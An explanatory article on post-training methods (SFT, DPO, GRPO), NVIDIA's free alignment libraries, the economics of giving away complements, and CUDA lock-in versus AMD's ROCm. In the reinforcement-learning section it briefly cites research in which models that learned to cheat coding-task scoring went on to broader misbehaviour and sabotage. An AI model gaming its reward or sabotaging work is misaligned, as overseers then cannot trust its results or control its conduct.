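# Why hardware and platform firms release post-training tools, and how this changes who aligns models

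## Post-training and the tools that make it easier

Post-training is the training a language model gets after it has learned from its main body of text. It shapes how the model answers, reasons and behaves, including which requests it declines. The companies behind the best-known models do this work in-house, but much of the software for it comes free from firms whose main business is something else. NVIDIA, which designs the graphics processors (GPUs) that most AI models run on, is the clearest case, and Microsoft, Google and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei have their own tools. These firms publish code, data and worked recipes that outsiders can use to change a model's behaviour, including to align it, which here means making it behave as its developers or users intend.

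In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?"

Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares a base model with a post-trained one on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that same model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow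 instructions with human feedback* (2022), which set the pattern for later recipes, likewise reports that InstructGPT has the same architecture as the older GPT-3 and differs only in its fine-tuning on human data.

Post-training therefore settles most of what a user sees, but how much it adds to the model's underlying abilities is less clear. Lambert thinks it mostly draws out abilities already present in the base model, and the gains can be large. The Allen Institute raised its small OLMoE model from 35 to 48 on an average of benchmarks while changing little besides the post-training. But he rejects the stronger "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that post-training teaches little more than a format, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems also raises a model's scores on other reasoning tests. Developers have also begun to use more computing power for post-training.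 DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, took 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. By 2026, a single experiment on how to scale such training could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 also found that developers increasingly rely on post-training for new capabilities.

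### The main methods

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by stronger models, and train the model to reproduce each answer token by token. Tülu 3 used about a million of these examples. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, except that the prompt does not count towards it, so the model learns to write answers rather than prompts.

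A reward model scores answers according to people's preferences. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs the score. Labellers compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give that answer a higher score. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores: 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). If A scores one point higher, that chance is 73%. The score only approximates what people want, so training too hard to raise it produces poor answers with high scores.

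Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer can train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get more weight. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning. It was also much simpler to run, and it spread quickly among open projects from late 2023.

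In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, something scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a reward model or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the result. Either way, the scoring needs care. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat the scoring of coding tasks then misbehaved more widely and even attempted sabotage.

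*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts post-training methods by where the answers used in training come from. Supervised fine-tuning and ordinary DPO use answers that already exist. Reinforcement learning needs new answers from the current model at every round, which makes it much harder to engineer.

### GRPO with four answers

*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls group relative policy optimization (GRPO) the workhorse for improving reasoning. The Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of similar size alongside the model to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO drops that network and instead compares several answers to the same question.

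Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and a checker gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. The rewards come out as 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5, and since every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, the standard deviation is 0.5 too. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

- correct answers: (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1
- wrong answers: (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1

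The four results, +1, −1, −1, +1, are the answers' "advantages". (This uses the population formula, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does. A program that uses the sample formula gets a standard deviation of about 0.58 and advantages of about 0.87 either way.)

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of the first and fourth answers more likely in their context, and those of the second and third less likely. This method is crude because it makes a correct line of algebra in a wrong answer less likely, along with the mistake that followed it. These errors average out only over many questions.

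Two mechanisms keep the change small. The first is clipping. With a typical clipping limit of 0.2, a token from a correct answer is no longer reinforced once it is 20% more likely than when the model wrote it, and a token from a wrong answer is no longer discouraged once it is 20% less likely. The second is a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference copy of the model, though many developers now leave it out.

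If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) points out. When only one answer in a large group is right or wrong, that answer gets a large advantage, positive or negative. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question, and one correct answer among 64 would have an advantage of about 7.9. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that skips the division by the standard deviation and would give the same answer an advantage of about 0.98. He is not sure that this is an improvement, since the problems a model rarely solves may be the ones most worth learning from.

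The choice that matters for alignment is the scoring rule, because the method trains a model toward whatever the rule rewards. A developer can award the 1 for correct proofs, for refusing to help with a weapon, or for helping with one.

### What a post-training library does

The formula takes a few lines of code, but the loop around it is harder to build. Without a post-training library, a developer would have to write code that generates answers, scores them, updates the model, and moves the new weights (the model's parameters) back to the processors that generate the next batch.

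Generating answers and updating the model suit different software. Specialised programs called inference engines generate text quickly, one token at a time. Updating the model takes far more memory and a different way of splitting it across GPUs. Most systems therefore run two engines and copy weights from one to the other. Answers also vary in length, and a reasoning model may write 100,000 tokens on one problem while processors that have finished the rest of the batch sit idle. Developers can avoid this wait by letting generation and training run out of step, but the model then trains on answers from a slightly older version of itself, and the library has to correct for that. It may have to make a correction even when the weights are identical, because the two engines round numbers differently and so compute slightly different probabilities for each token.

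NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner is a good historical example because its makers timed each part. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, ran PPO, which in their setup involves four large models: the one in training, a frozen reference copy, the reward model, and the network that predicts scores. Using Llama 3 70B and 96 GPUs, one step took 53.7 seconds. Generating the answers took 35.8 of those seconds, the update itself 8.5, and refreshing the weights in the inference engine 3.1. The team then removed one component at a time:

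| Setup | Seconds per step | Relative to full system |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 53.7 | 1x |
| Without the fast inference engine | 372.2 | 6.9x |
| Without re-splitting the model for generation | 207.6 | 3.9x |
| Without refreshing weights in place | 169.0 | 3.2x |
| Without letting the models work in parallel | 82.8 | 1.5x |

The team used 1,008 GPUs for Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest open model, and generation took 140 of the 165 seconds in each step.

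NVIDIA took these measurements on its own chips and compared the library only with weaker versions of itself, not with rivals. The results still show how much engineering a free library can save. A competent team that wrote the same algorithm without the fast engine would have waited nearly seven times as long or paid for far more hardware. The effect on the model was modest by comparison. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test with a ten-point scale, rose from 7.96 to 8.13.

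NVIDIA stopped maintaining NeMo-Aligner in May 2025 and archived it that November. On its *NeMo Aligner* page, NVIDIA directs users to a successor, NeMo RL, which it describes as a "scalable and modular post-training library". The newer library takes less work to use. In NVIDIA's introductory example, a developer trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with GRPO by running three commands, one for each maximum answer length, and the resulting model outscores OpenAI's o1 on the 2024 AIME contest. Ready-made configuration files specify the dataset and training settings, so a newcomer who runs them unchanged adopts NVIDIA's choices for both.

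There are many libraries like NeMo RL. Zhang and colleagues compare 14 of them, including TRL from the model-sharing company Hugging Face and Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat. All 14 can manage generating answers and updating the model, and most can also check whether capability has really improved. None has an entry under "risk auditing", the survey's term for looking for unsafe behaviour and other harmful changes that capability scores can hide. Developers can run such checks with other software, but the training library will not prompt them to.

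### What firms give away

Training code is only one of the things that these firms release, and the others leave the developer in quite different positions.

| Release | What a developer gets | Example from NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Library | Code that runs training methods | NeMo RL, free to use and modify under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Dataset | Prompts, answers and ratings to train on | HelpSteer2, a collection of rated answers |
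| Reward or guard model | A trained model that scores answers, or one that checks inputs and outputs for unsafe content | A reward model built on Llama 3 70B |
| Hosted service | Use of a model on the firm's own machines | Free trials of models aligned with NeMo-Aligner |

One announcement can cover several kinds of release. NVIDIA's *NeMo Aligner* page offered the library, two reward models, and free trials of the finished chat models with no registration, while the toolkit was still in its early stages.

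Developers who use a post-training library choose their own rule for scoring a model's outputs. A dataset or reward model supplies a rule that reflects the judgement of the people who wrote the rating guidelines and hired the raters. A free reward model therefore influences other people's models more directly than free code does. A guard model runs beside the main model without changing its weights, so a developer who dislikes its results can switch it off. A firm that provides a hosted service keeps control of the machines, so it can change the model or withdraw it.

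These tools would matter much less without open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. With an open-weight model and a post-training library, a downstream developer (a person or firm that modifies or deploys a model someone else trained) can redo any part of the post-training without asking anyone. Users of a closed model can change it only as far as its owner's service permits. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in capability.

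Free tools could change who aligns models in three ways. They could spread safety practice, because a small team that could never have built the training loop can now start from a recipe tuned by experienced engineers. They could make safety training easier to lose or remove, since the same loop can train a model towards any score, and even well-meant retraining may weaken a model's refusals. And they could make developers depend on one vendor, if software tuned for one firm's chips runs badly on another's. All three can easily happen at once. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model with a free library might adopt better testing habits, weaken some of the model's refusals without noticing, and find two years later that changing chips means rebuilding the whole pipeline.

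## Why a firm gives away what its product needs

NVIDIA pays engineers to write NeMo RL, a post-training library, and charges nothing for it. The usual economic explanation is that chips and post-training software are complements, so each is worth more to someone who also has the other. A firm that sells one gains when the other gets cheaper, and it may gain enough to pay for the other itself.

Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former Microsoft product manager, turned this into business advice in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his blog. He pointed out that when flights to Miami become cheaper, more people want hotel rooms there. A firm should therefore want its complements to sell for as little as possible, ideally at the "commodity price" that results when many competitors offer indistinguishable goods. He called pushing them down to that price commoditizing a complement. IBM did this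 with its first PC by publishing the machine's interfaces, so that other firms could make cheap memory cards, hard drives and printers for it. Microsoft then did the same to IBM's PC. It had kept the right to license its operating system to other manufacturers, and as they copied the PC and drove its price down, Microsoft sold an operating system for each copy.

Spolsky counts the time it takes to set up a product and retrain people as part of its price, so a free library that takes a team two months to get working is still expensive. NVIDIA's three-command example lowers this part of the price.

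In *Laws of Tech*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern treats the strategy as a contest over who gets paid. A smartphone needs chips, a radio, an operating system and apps. The customer pays for the whole, and the technology doesn't determine each supplier's share. A firm does best when it faces little competition in its own layer and the firms in neighbouring layers face a lot. It could instead try to own every layer, but that takes far more capital and means competing with specialists in each.

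### Copper, zinc and the price of brass

Augustin Cournot worked out the mathematics in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838). He imagined that copper and zinc were useful only for making brass, and that one person owned all the copper and another all the zinc. Each owner sets the price that brings in the most money, given what the other charges. Cournot proved that brass then costs more than it would if one person owned both metals. Unlike rivals selling the same good, who push its price down, two monopolists selling goods that people must buy together push the total price up, so buyers would be better off if the monopolists merged. Economists often call this double marginalization, a term that also covers a manufacturer and a shop that each add a margin to the same product.

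F(p) is the amount of brass people buy at price p, and F′(p) is the rate at which that amount changes as p rises. A single owner charges the price at which F(p) + p·F′(p) = 0. With two owners the condition becomes F(p) + ½p·F′(p) = 0, which gives a higher price. With n owners the ½ becomes 1/n, so the price rises with each additional monopolist.

The same reasoning applies to a chip and a post-training tool. Suppose each is useless without the other, a different firm sells each, and both cost nothing to make. Buyers take Q = 100 − (c + t) sets, where c is the chip's price and t is the tool's. The chip maker earns c × (100 − c − t), which is largest when c is half of 100 − t. The tool maker likewise sets t at half of 100 − c. Both conditions hold only when each firm charges 33.3. Buyers then pay 66.7 for a set and buy 33.3 sets, and each firm earns 1,111.

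Both firms would earn more if both charged less. If the chip maker cut its price by 1, one more set would sell, and the tool maker would take in another 33.3. But none of that money goes to the chip maker, so it has no reason to lower its price.

Now suppose the tool is free. The chip maker's best price is 50, and it sells 50 chips:

| | Two separate monopolists | Free tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chip price | 33.3 | 50 |
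| Tool price | 33.3 | 0 |
| Total price to the buyer | 66.7 | 50 |
| Sets sold | 33.3 | 50 |
| Chip maker's profit | 1,111 | 2,500 |
| Tool maker's profit | 1,111 | 0 |

The chip maker earns 1,389 more than before, so it would pay up to that amount to make the tool free. Buyers pay a quarter less for a set, even though the chip's price has risen by half. The tool maker loses its entire profit of 1,111, which accounts for most of the chip maker's gain. The two firms' combined profit rises by only 278, from 2,222 to 2,500.

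Companies that might sell tools can anticipate this. Gawer and Henderson (2007), in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, studied how Intel dealt with firms that made complements to its processors. Intel believed it could not enter all of these markets itself, so it needed many other firms to do so. Those firms had good reason to fear that Intel would squeeze their profits once they had invested. Intel used its organisational structure and internal processes to make its promises of restraint more believable.

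The fear may be exaggerated in some markets. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* tracked 6,620 apps around Google's 2015 entry into the market for photography apps on its own Android platform, and found substantially more innovation in complementary apps afterward. But a photo app can offer features that Google's lacks, while a start-up selling a post-training library may have less room to differentiate itself if the free one does the same job.

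The example shows why a chip maker wants the tool to be cheap, but not why it should be free. A firm that owned both products could charge 25 for each and still earn 2,500. But giving the tool away has practical advantages. An extra copy of software costs almost nothing to make, and outsiders can test and improve code that they can read. An open licence also works as a promise to developers, who may worry that the owner will charge more once they have spent months learning the tool. Lerner and Tirole (2002) point out in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* that a platform owner cannot raise the price of something it has released under a permissive licence.

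### When several firms sell chips

A free tool that runs equally well on every chip helps every chip maker, including those that paid nothing for it. If one firm captures a share s of the added chip profit, and the tool costs C to build and maintain, the firm should fund it when s × 1,389 is greater than C. If C is 500, s must be above 36%. A firm that captures 25% would earn 347, which is less than the tool costs. Two such firms would earn 694 together and could profitably split the cost, though each would rather the other paid. For this reason, Lerner and Tirole expected companies' subsidies for open source to stay limited unless the firms that benefit organise a consortium.

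In *Razors and Blades Myth(s)*, Picker raises a similar problem with the familiar story of the firm that gives away razor handles to sell blades. If the profit is in the blades, a firm does better to "let the other guy sell the razors at a loss".

A chip maker can get round this by making the tool run best on its own chips. With a neutral tool, a firm with 30% of the market would receive 30% of the 1,389 in added profit, or 417, which is less than the 500 the tool costs. If the firm tunes the tool so that 60% of the added profit comes from its own chips, it gains 833. Tuning will put some people off, but even if the total gain shrank by a quarter, the firm would still receive 625. Its engineers need only optimise for the chips they have and leave rivals to write their own support. Hewlett-Packard did something similar when it released one of its programming tools to help outsiders adapt the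 free operating system Linux to its processors.

Sun Microsystems did the opposite. It sold computers but promoted Java, a programming language whose programs could run on any manufacturer's machine. Spolsky thought this was a mistake because it made Sun's computers interchangeable with everyone else's. He also argued that software can commoditize hardware far more easily than the reverse, because a thin layer of code can hide the differences between two machines, while even small differences between two programs are enough to stop people from switching. A chip maker that funded a perfectly portable post-training library would run the same risk as Sun.

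The 36% threshold is probably too low. It assumes that chip makers would share a fixed gain of 1,389, but that is the gain to a chip monopolist, who can raise the price from 33.3 to 50. Competing chip makers would undercut each other and pass much of the gain on to buyers. The example also starts from a tool sold at a monopoly price, whereas Hugging Face already gives away TRL, and other libraries are free too. Another free tool can increase chip sales only if it is better than these. If it raised demand from 100 − c to 110 − c, even a chip monopolist would charge 55 and earn 3,025, a gain of 525. A firm would need to capture 95% of that gain to cover a cost of 500, so on these numbers hardly any firm would fund a neutral tool.

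Other omissions make the example too pessimistic. It covers a single period, but a developer who learns a tool this year may keep buying compatible chips for a decade. A firm that trains its own models also needs much of this code anyway, so publishing it adds little cost.

### Four predictions

If firms release tools to sell complements, a firm that gives something away should also sell a product that people use with it, and should give up little by doing so. According to Lerner and Tirole, the extra profit on the paid product must exceed whatever the firm could have earned by selling the free one. A chip maker that has never sold training software easily meets this condition, unlike a company that earns its money by selling access to models. Gwern observes that firms selling hardware or advertising release many models and datasets, while OpenAI, which sells the use of its models, has released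 far fewer. One exception was its speech-recognition model Whisper, which let people talk to the models OpenAI charged for.

Giving models away is risky for a firm with no strong paid product, as Stability AI found. It funded and released the Stable Diffusion image generators, but there was little demand for its own hosting and customisation services. Gwern lists companies that rent out GPUs cheaply among those who gained instead. CoreWeave, one such company, had been an early funder of EleutherAI, a group that set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3.

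The free product should also work best with the paid one, since this raises the firm's share of the gain. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) cites Widder and colleagues, who point out that Google built TensorFlow, its free machine-learning framework, to work smoothly with its own TPU chips, which are central to its cloud business. The connection can also be looser. A small company can run a free model by itself, but it cannot reproduce the optimisations and computing power of the large firms' paid platforms.

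Firms with larger market shares can be expected to spend more on free tools, because they keep more of the benefit. The evidence for this is mixed. Lerner and Tirole argue that a firm is most tempted to release a product's code when it is too small to compete in that product or has fallen far behind. In a model by Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, too, firms with lower-quality products are generally more prone to open some of their technology. These arguments are mostly about firms opening something they might otherwise sell, where a firm that is behind has less to lose. Chip makers of any size give up little by releasing training software, so the arguments do not directly contradict the prediction for them. But a small chip maker may also spend heavily on free tools to win a larger share, in which case its current share would be a poor guide to its spending.

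A firm should also stop supporting a free product once it no longer gains from it. In 2000 Wizards of the Coast, the owner of the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, released the core rules under an open licence. Ryan Dancey, the executive behind the plan, expected other publishers to adopt the system and their customers to buy the company's expensive rulebook. The plan worked, and Gwern credits it with much of the game's revival in the 2010s. In 2022, when the game was far more popular, the company tried to introduce a new licence. It backed down after a coalition of publishers threatened to defend the old licence in court and leave for a system of their own.

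IBM had tried something similar after its open PC design let in too many competitors. It patented the next version of the internal connection for add-on cards so that rivals would have to pay for a licence, but that attempt also failed.

An open licence therefore lets people keep using code that a firm has already released, but it doesn't oblige the firm to fix bugs or adapt the code to new models. NVIDIA archived NeMo-Aligner, but this is weak evidence for this prediction because the company replaced it with another free library.

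### Other reasons to release software

Firms also give software away for reasons other than selling a complement. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, examined 43 AI projects that companies had donated to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software. He read the technical pitches and blog posts that accompanied the donations, then surveyed and interviewed people involved. The companies' reasons included attracting outside contributors, reducing development costs and influencing industry standards. Individual developers at the companies often championed and arranged the donations, so a release may start with an engineer who believes in open source and gain a business case only later.

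Shared maintenance is one of the simpler motives. Several firms may need the same software without competing over it, and each saves money if others help fix it. Henkel (2006), in *The Jukebox Mode of Innovation*, based a model of this on embedded Linux, the version of the operating system that runs inside devices such as phones and machines. In his model, two competing firms need the same two technologies but depend on them to different degrees. Each can then share improvements to the technology that matters less to its own product, and benefit from what its rival shares in return.

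Firms also learn from outside users, who find bugs, try unexpected applications and publish improvements without being paid. A leaked Google memo that Osborne quotes urged the company to "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us". But when Netscape published part of its web browser's code in 1998, it got only about two dozen contributions from outside developers in the first year. Lerner and Tirole mostly blame the code, whose parts were so interdependent that an outsider could hardly change one without understanding the rest. They add that many programmers distrusted Netscape because it at first reserved the right to turn their work back into a private product.

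Releasing free tools helps a firm recruit. Good engineers like to work where others can see what they have done. Universities can also teach software that costs nothing, so a firm whose library has become standard in graduate courses can hire people who already know it.

Setting a standard is harder to separate from selling a complement. In the 1980s the computer maker DEC funded the X Window System, free software for displaying windows on a screen, because it feared that Sun's version would become the standard for Unix workstations. When all manufacturers could use the same free display software, they had to compete on hardware, where DEC was strong. A standard can also help a firm that sells nothing connected with it. Meta has argued that it can more easily bring outside innovations into its products when the rest of the industry builds on its software.

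### What would count against the theory

With enough ingenuity, one can find a complement for almost any free product. Spolsky explained AOL Time Warner's spending on a free web browser by calling browsers a complement of entertainment, though he admitted that Netscape's managers probably had no such strategy and had gone along with their programmers. When Sun acted against what he saw as its interest, he attributed this to anger at Microsoft. If every firm that departs from the theory is said to have blundered, no release can count as evidence against it. Gwern makes a similar complaint about people who explain every odd project as good publicity, but his own examples, which range from restaurants to genome sequencing, were chosen because they seemed to fit.

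The clearest evidence against the theory would be a chip maker with a small market share that paid for years to make its free library run just as well on rivals' chips. Other evidence against it would be firms that kept up their spending on free tools after they stopped selling the paid product, or small chip makers that regularly spent as much as the market leader with no prospect of gaining share. A library that runs best on its maker's chips is only weak evidence for the theory, because engineers who only wanted to share their work would also have tested it mainly on their employer's machines.

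PyTorch, the free framework that most machine-learning researchers use, comes close to a real test. Meta created and controlled it until September 2022, when it handed control to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, with NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Amazon on the board. The code was already open, so the handover gave outsiders a say in PyTorch's future but no new right to use it. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, reasoned that this should matter most to chip makers, which invest in code that connects PyTorch to their own chips. Meta could have made that investment worthless by dropping support for the code, a danger economists call hold-up. App developers and cloud companies faced less risk because they depended only on general features that Meta was unlikely to change.

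The two researchers tracked 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023, and in some comparisons used contributors to Google's TensorFlow as a control group. Participation by outside firms rose by about 25% and stayed higher. Chip makers accounted for the increase, while app developers and cloud companies contributed at the same rate as before. A general wish to learn or recruit would not easily explain that difference. However, the result comes from one project, and some of the firms that joined the board may have known about the change months ahead. It also concerns chip makers' work on another company's free software, which is a smaller commitment than releasing and maintaining their own.

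Meta fits this explanation less well. It earned its money from advertising and sold neither chips nor cloud computing, yet its employees had made more than 70% of the changes to PyTorch's code before it gave up control. Its contributions then fell sharply, as one would expect of a firm with less at stake. Gwern counts AI software as a complement of advertising, but it is hard to think of a product that such a broad definition would exclude. Mark Zuckerberg gave shareholders a simpler reason. He said PyTorch's popularity had "been very valuable for us" because outside researchers who built on it produced work that Meta could easily use.

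## What CUDA and Android show about free platforms

Long before the first post-training libraries, NVIDIA and Google each built a large business around free software. Programmers use NVIDIA's CUDA to write software for its GPUs. NVIDIA owns the code and restricts its use to its own chips, and it makes its money by selling those chips. Google's phone operating system, Android, is open source, so any manufacturer can copy and change it. Google makes its money from search advertising, and for years it used contracts to ensure that Android phones came with its search engine.

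### How CUDA became the standard

NVIDIA designed its GPUs to compute the pixels of an image at once, so each chip has many simple processors that work in parallel. CUDA, which came out in early 2007, let programmers use those processors for other kinds of work. A programmer writes a kernel, a short function that handles one small piece of a job, and the GPU runs thousands of copies at the same time. For example, to add two lists of a million numbers, a programmer writes a kernel that adds one pair, and the GPU runs it once for each pair.

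Bryan Catanzaro, now a vice-president at NVIDIA, was a graduate student at Berkeley in 2006 when the company's chief scientist, David Kirk, came to show researchers CUDA. Catanzaro was working on machine learning with FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure. In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview with Nathan Lambert, he recalls rewriting part of his training code in CUDA in about fifteen minutes. It ran roughly 200 times faster than his version for an ordinary processor, though this overstates the GPU's advantage because the older code did only one thing at a time. He was at least as impressed by how easy the rewrite had been, and he gave up on FPGAs.

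Besides giving talks, Kirk taught a course at the University of Illinois with Wen-mei Hwu, an engineering professor, according to Petersen (2007) in *Illinois and NVIDIA prepare students for parallel computing revolution*. Hwu held a professorship named after a founder of AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in graphics chips. Students practised in CUDA on chips with 128 processors, when most universities offered parallel programming only as a graduate elective. ECE ILLINOIS's *University of Illinois named world's first CUDA Center of Excellence* reports that Kirk flew in by corporate jet every week.

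NVIDIA then turned this into a programme. To become a "CUDA Center of Excellence", a university had to teach a CUDA class and use CUDA in its research, usually in several laboratories. In return it received money and equipment. NVIDIA (2008) explained these terms when it chose Illinois as the first centre and gave it $500,000. It had already donated 64 GPUs to the university for a computing cluster worth $800,000.

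Nagel reported in *Nvidia CUDA Helps Bring Parallel Programming to the Classroom* (2007) that more than 20 universities had adopted CUDA by November 2007. Less than three years later, NVIDIA (2010) counted more than 350 universities teaching it and more than 100,000 programmers developing applications for GPUs. Both figures come from the company and may be generous, but they still show that CUDA was widely taught before AI became a large market for chips.

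Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, was one of the people writing CUDA code. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, recounts that Krizhevsky had written a program called cuda-convnet, which trained neural networks on a collection of small images. In 2011 his fellow student Ilya Sutskever persuaded him to try it on ImageNet, a far larger collection. Krizhevsky extended the program to use several GPUs and trained the network on a computer with two NVIDIA cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. The network, AlexNet, outperformed its competitors in 2012. After that, the share of leading computer vision papers that used neural networks rose from almost none to almost all.

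Catanzaro, who works at NVIDIA, probably overstates the company's role when he credits AlexNet to its support for outside research. A Swiss laboratory had won four image-recognition contests in 2011 with another network trained on GPUs, so researchers would likely have adopted GPUs anyway. NVIDIA's years of teaching and donations made it more likely that they would use CUDA when they did. Catanzaro himself points out that NVIDIA could not have planned AlexNet, and the company promoted CUDA for about six years before its most valuable use appeared.

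### Why leaving became expensive

A kernel is fast only if it suits the chip's memory and processors, which change with every generation. After AlexNet, each research group had to write and tune its own kernels, then tune them again for new chips. To end this duplication, Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) presented a free library of the calculations that neural networks use most in *cuDNN*. Most of them worked at NVIDIA, though Catanzaro was then at the Chinese company Baidu.

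cuDNN's handling of convolution, the main calculation in image networks, shows how much work goes into a good kernel. A convolution slides a small filter across an image. GPUs can do this quickly by multiplying two large tables of numbers, but the filter's positions overlap, so laying out the image as a table means copying most values many times. In one cuDNN test, a batch of 128 images takes up about 25 megabytes, while the full table for an 11-by-11 filter would take up about 2.6 gigabytes. cuDNN avoids storing that table by building one small tile at a time in the chip's fast memory, and it fetches data for the next tile while multiplying the current one. The best tile size and timing depend on the chip, so an engineer would have to work them out again for a rival's chip.

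Users benefited immediately from cuDNN, which made Caffe, a popular program for training image networks, run a standard model 36% faster without changes to its core. Users did not need to retune anything when the team moved from one NVIDIA chip to a newer design. Chetlur and colleagues noted that engineers could write similar routines for other platforms, but somebody would have to pay for the work.

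Most researchers no longer had to write CUDA themselves. They used a framework such as Caffe, which called cuDNN, and cuDNN ran only on NVIDIA's GPUs. A rival with an equally good chip therefore had to supply its own version of all the software beneath the framework, while NVIDIA kept adding to its version.

Suppose switching to a rival's chips would cut a firm's chip spending by 20%, but moving the firm's software would take five engineers a year at $300,000 each, or $1.5 million. A firm that spends $50 million a year on chips would save $10 million a year and should move. One that spends $5 million would save only $1 million a year and need eighteen months to recover the cost, assuming nothing went wrong and NVIDIA did not cut its prices. The largest buyers are therefore likely to leave first, and small ones may stay even when the alternative is cheaper.

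### The licence and the ways around it

NVIDIA's end-user licence for CUDA 13.0 adds legal limits to these costs. The *EULA* (2025) lets developers use the toolkit only to write applications for systems with NVIDIA GPUs. They may modify the sample code but little else. NVIDIA can end the licence if it decides that continued use is no longer commercially viable, or if a user sues it over the toolkit. NeMo RL's open licence, by contrast, lets anyone adapt its code for another company's chips.

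Another clause bars developers from reverse engineering the CUDA toolkit's output to translate it for a non-NVIDIA platform. This affects translation layers, which convert the instructions in software compiled for one chip so that it can run on another. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (2024) reports that the clause has been in the online licence since 2021 and that NVIDIA later added it to the files that come with CUDA 11.6 and newer versions. The article suggests that NVIDIA was targeting ZLUDA, a translation layer that both Intel and AMD had backed and then abandoned, and Chinese GPU makers that advertise CUDA compatibility.

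The clause leaves other ways to move:

| Way to leave CUDA | What the developer needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a finished program | Only the compiled program | NVIDIA's licence |
| Convert and recompile the source code | The source code and a conversion tool from AMD or Intel | Retuning it for speed |
| Write in a framework such as PyTorch | Code with no CUDA of its own | Depends on the rival's libraries |
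| Have an AI agent write new kernels | The rival's chips and reliable tests | Checking the agent's work |

According to Tom's Hardware, recompiling remains legal. A ban on translation mostly affects commercial programs whose buyers never see the source code. It matters less for post-training because most popular libraries are open source, so engineers can change them directly.

### How close the substitutes have come

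AMD's alternative to CUDA is ROCm, much of which is open source. In late 2024 it was a poor substitute. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, spent five months testing AMD's MI300X chip for training. On paper, the chip should have had a huge advantage over NVIDIA's H100 and H200 in specifications and cost, but its actual performance fell short.

The research firm SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with CUDA, but it had changed its mind by July 2026. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) of SemiAnalysis give AMD a "great chance of success" if it can fix production problems with its newest server racks and give its programmers enough GPUs to test on. They are unusually well placed to judge ROCm, AMD's GPU software, because they use it daily and report more bugs than anyone else. They also have a part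 in its success, because they have helped AMD get its code into other projects.

They found that AMD had made the most progress on single servers, which typically hold eight GPUs. Running one large model across many servers is harder. DeepSeek-R1, for example, contains 256 "experts", sections of the network that each handle only some of the tokens. Spreading them over 64 GPUs instead of eight reduces the number on each GPU from 32 to four, which leaves more memory for serving users. Developers can also speed up the model by using some servers to process prompts and others to generate answers. Open software for NVIDIA's chips has combined these two techniques since early 2024, but the first public recipes for AMD's chips came out in January 2026.

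AMD's versions of these features work separately but can fail when a developer combines them. Until AMD fixed the fault in March 2026, one combination produced scores near zero for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although the model scored above 95% with one of the features turned off. Another fault remained in July. When the servers handled 64 requests at once, the score dropped to about 80%, compared with about 94% at every other load tested.

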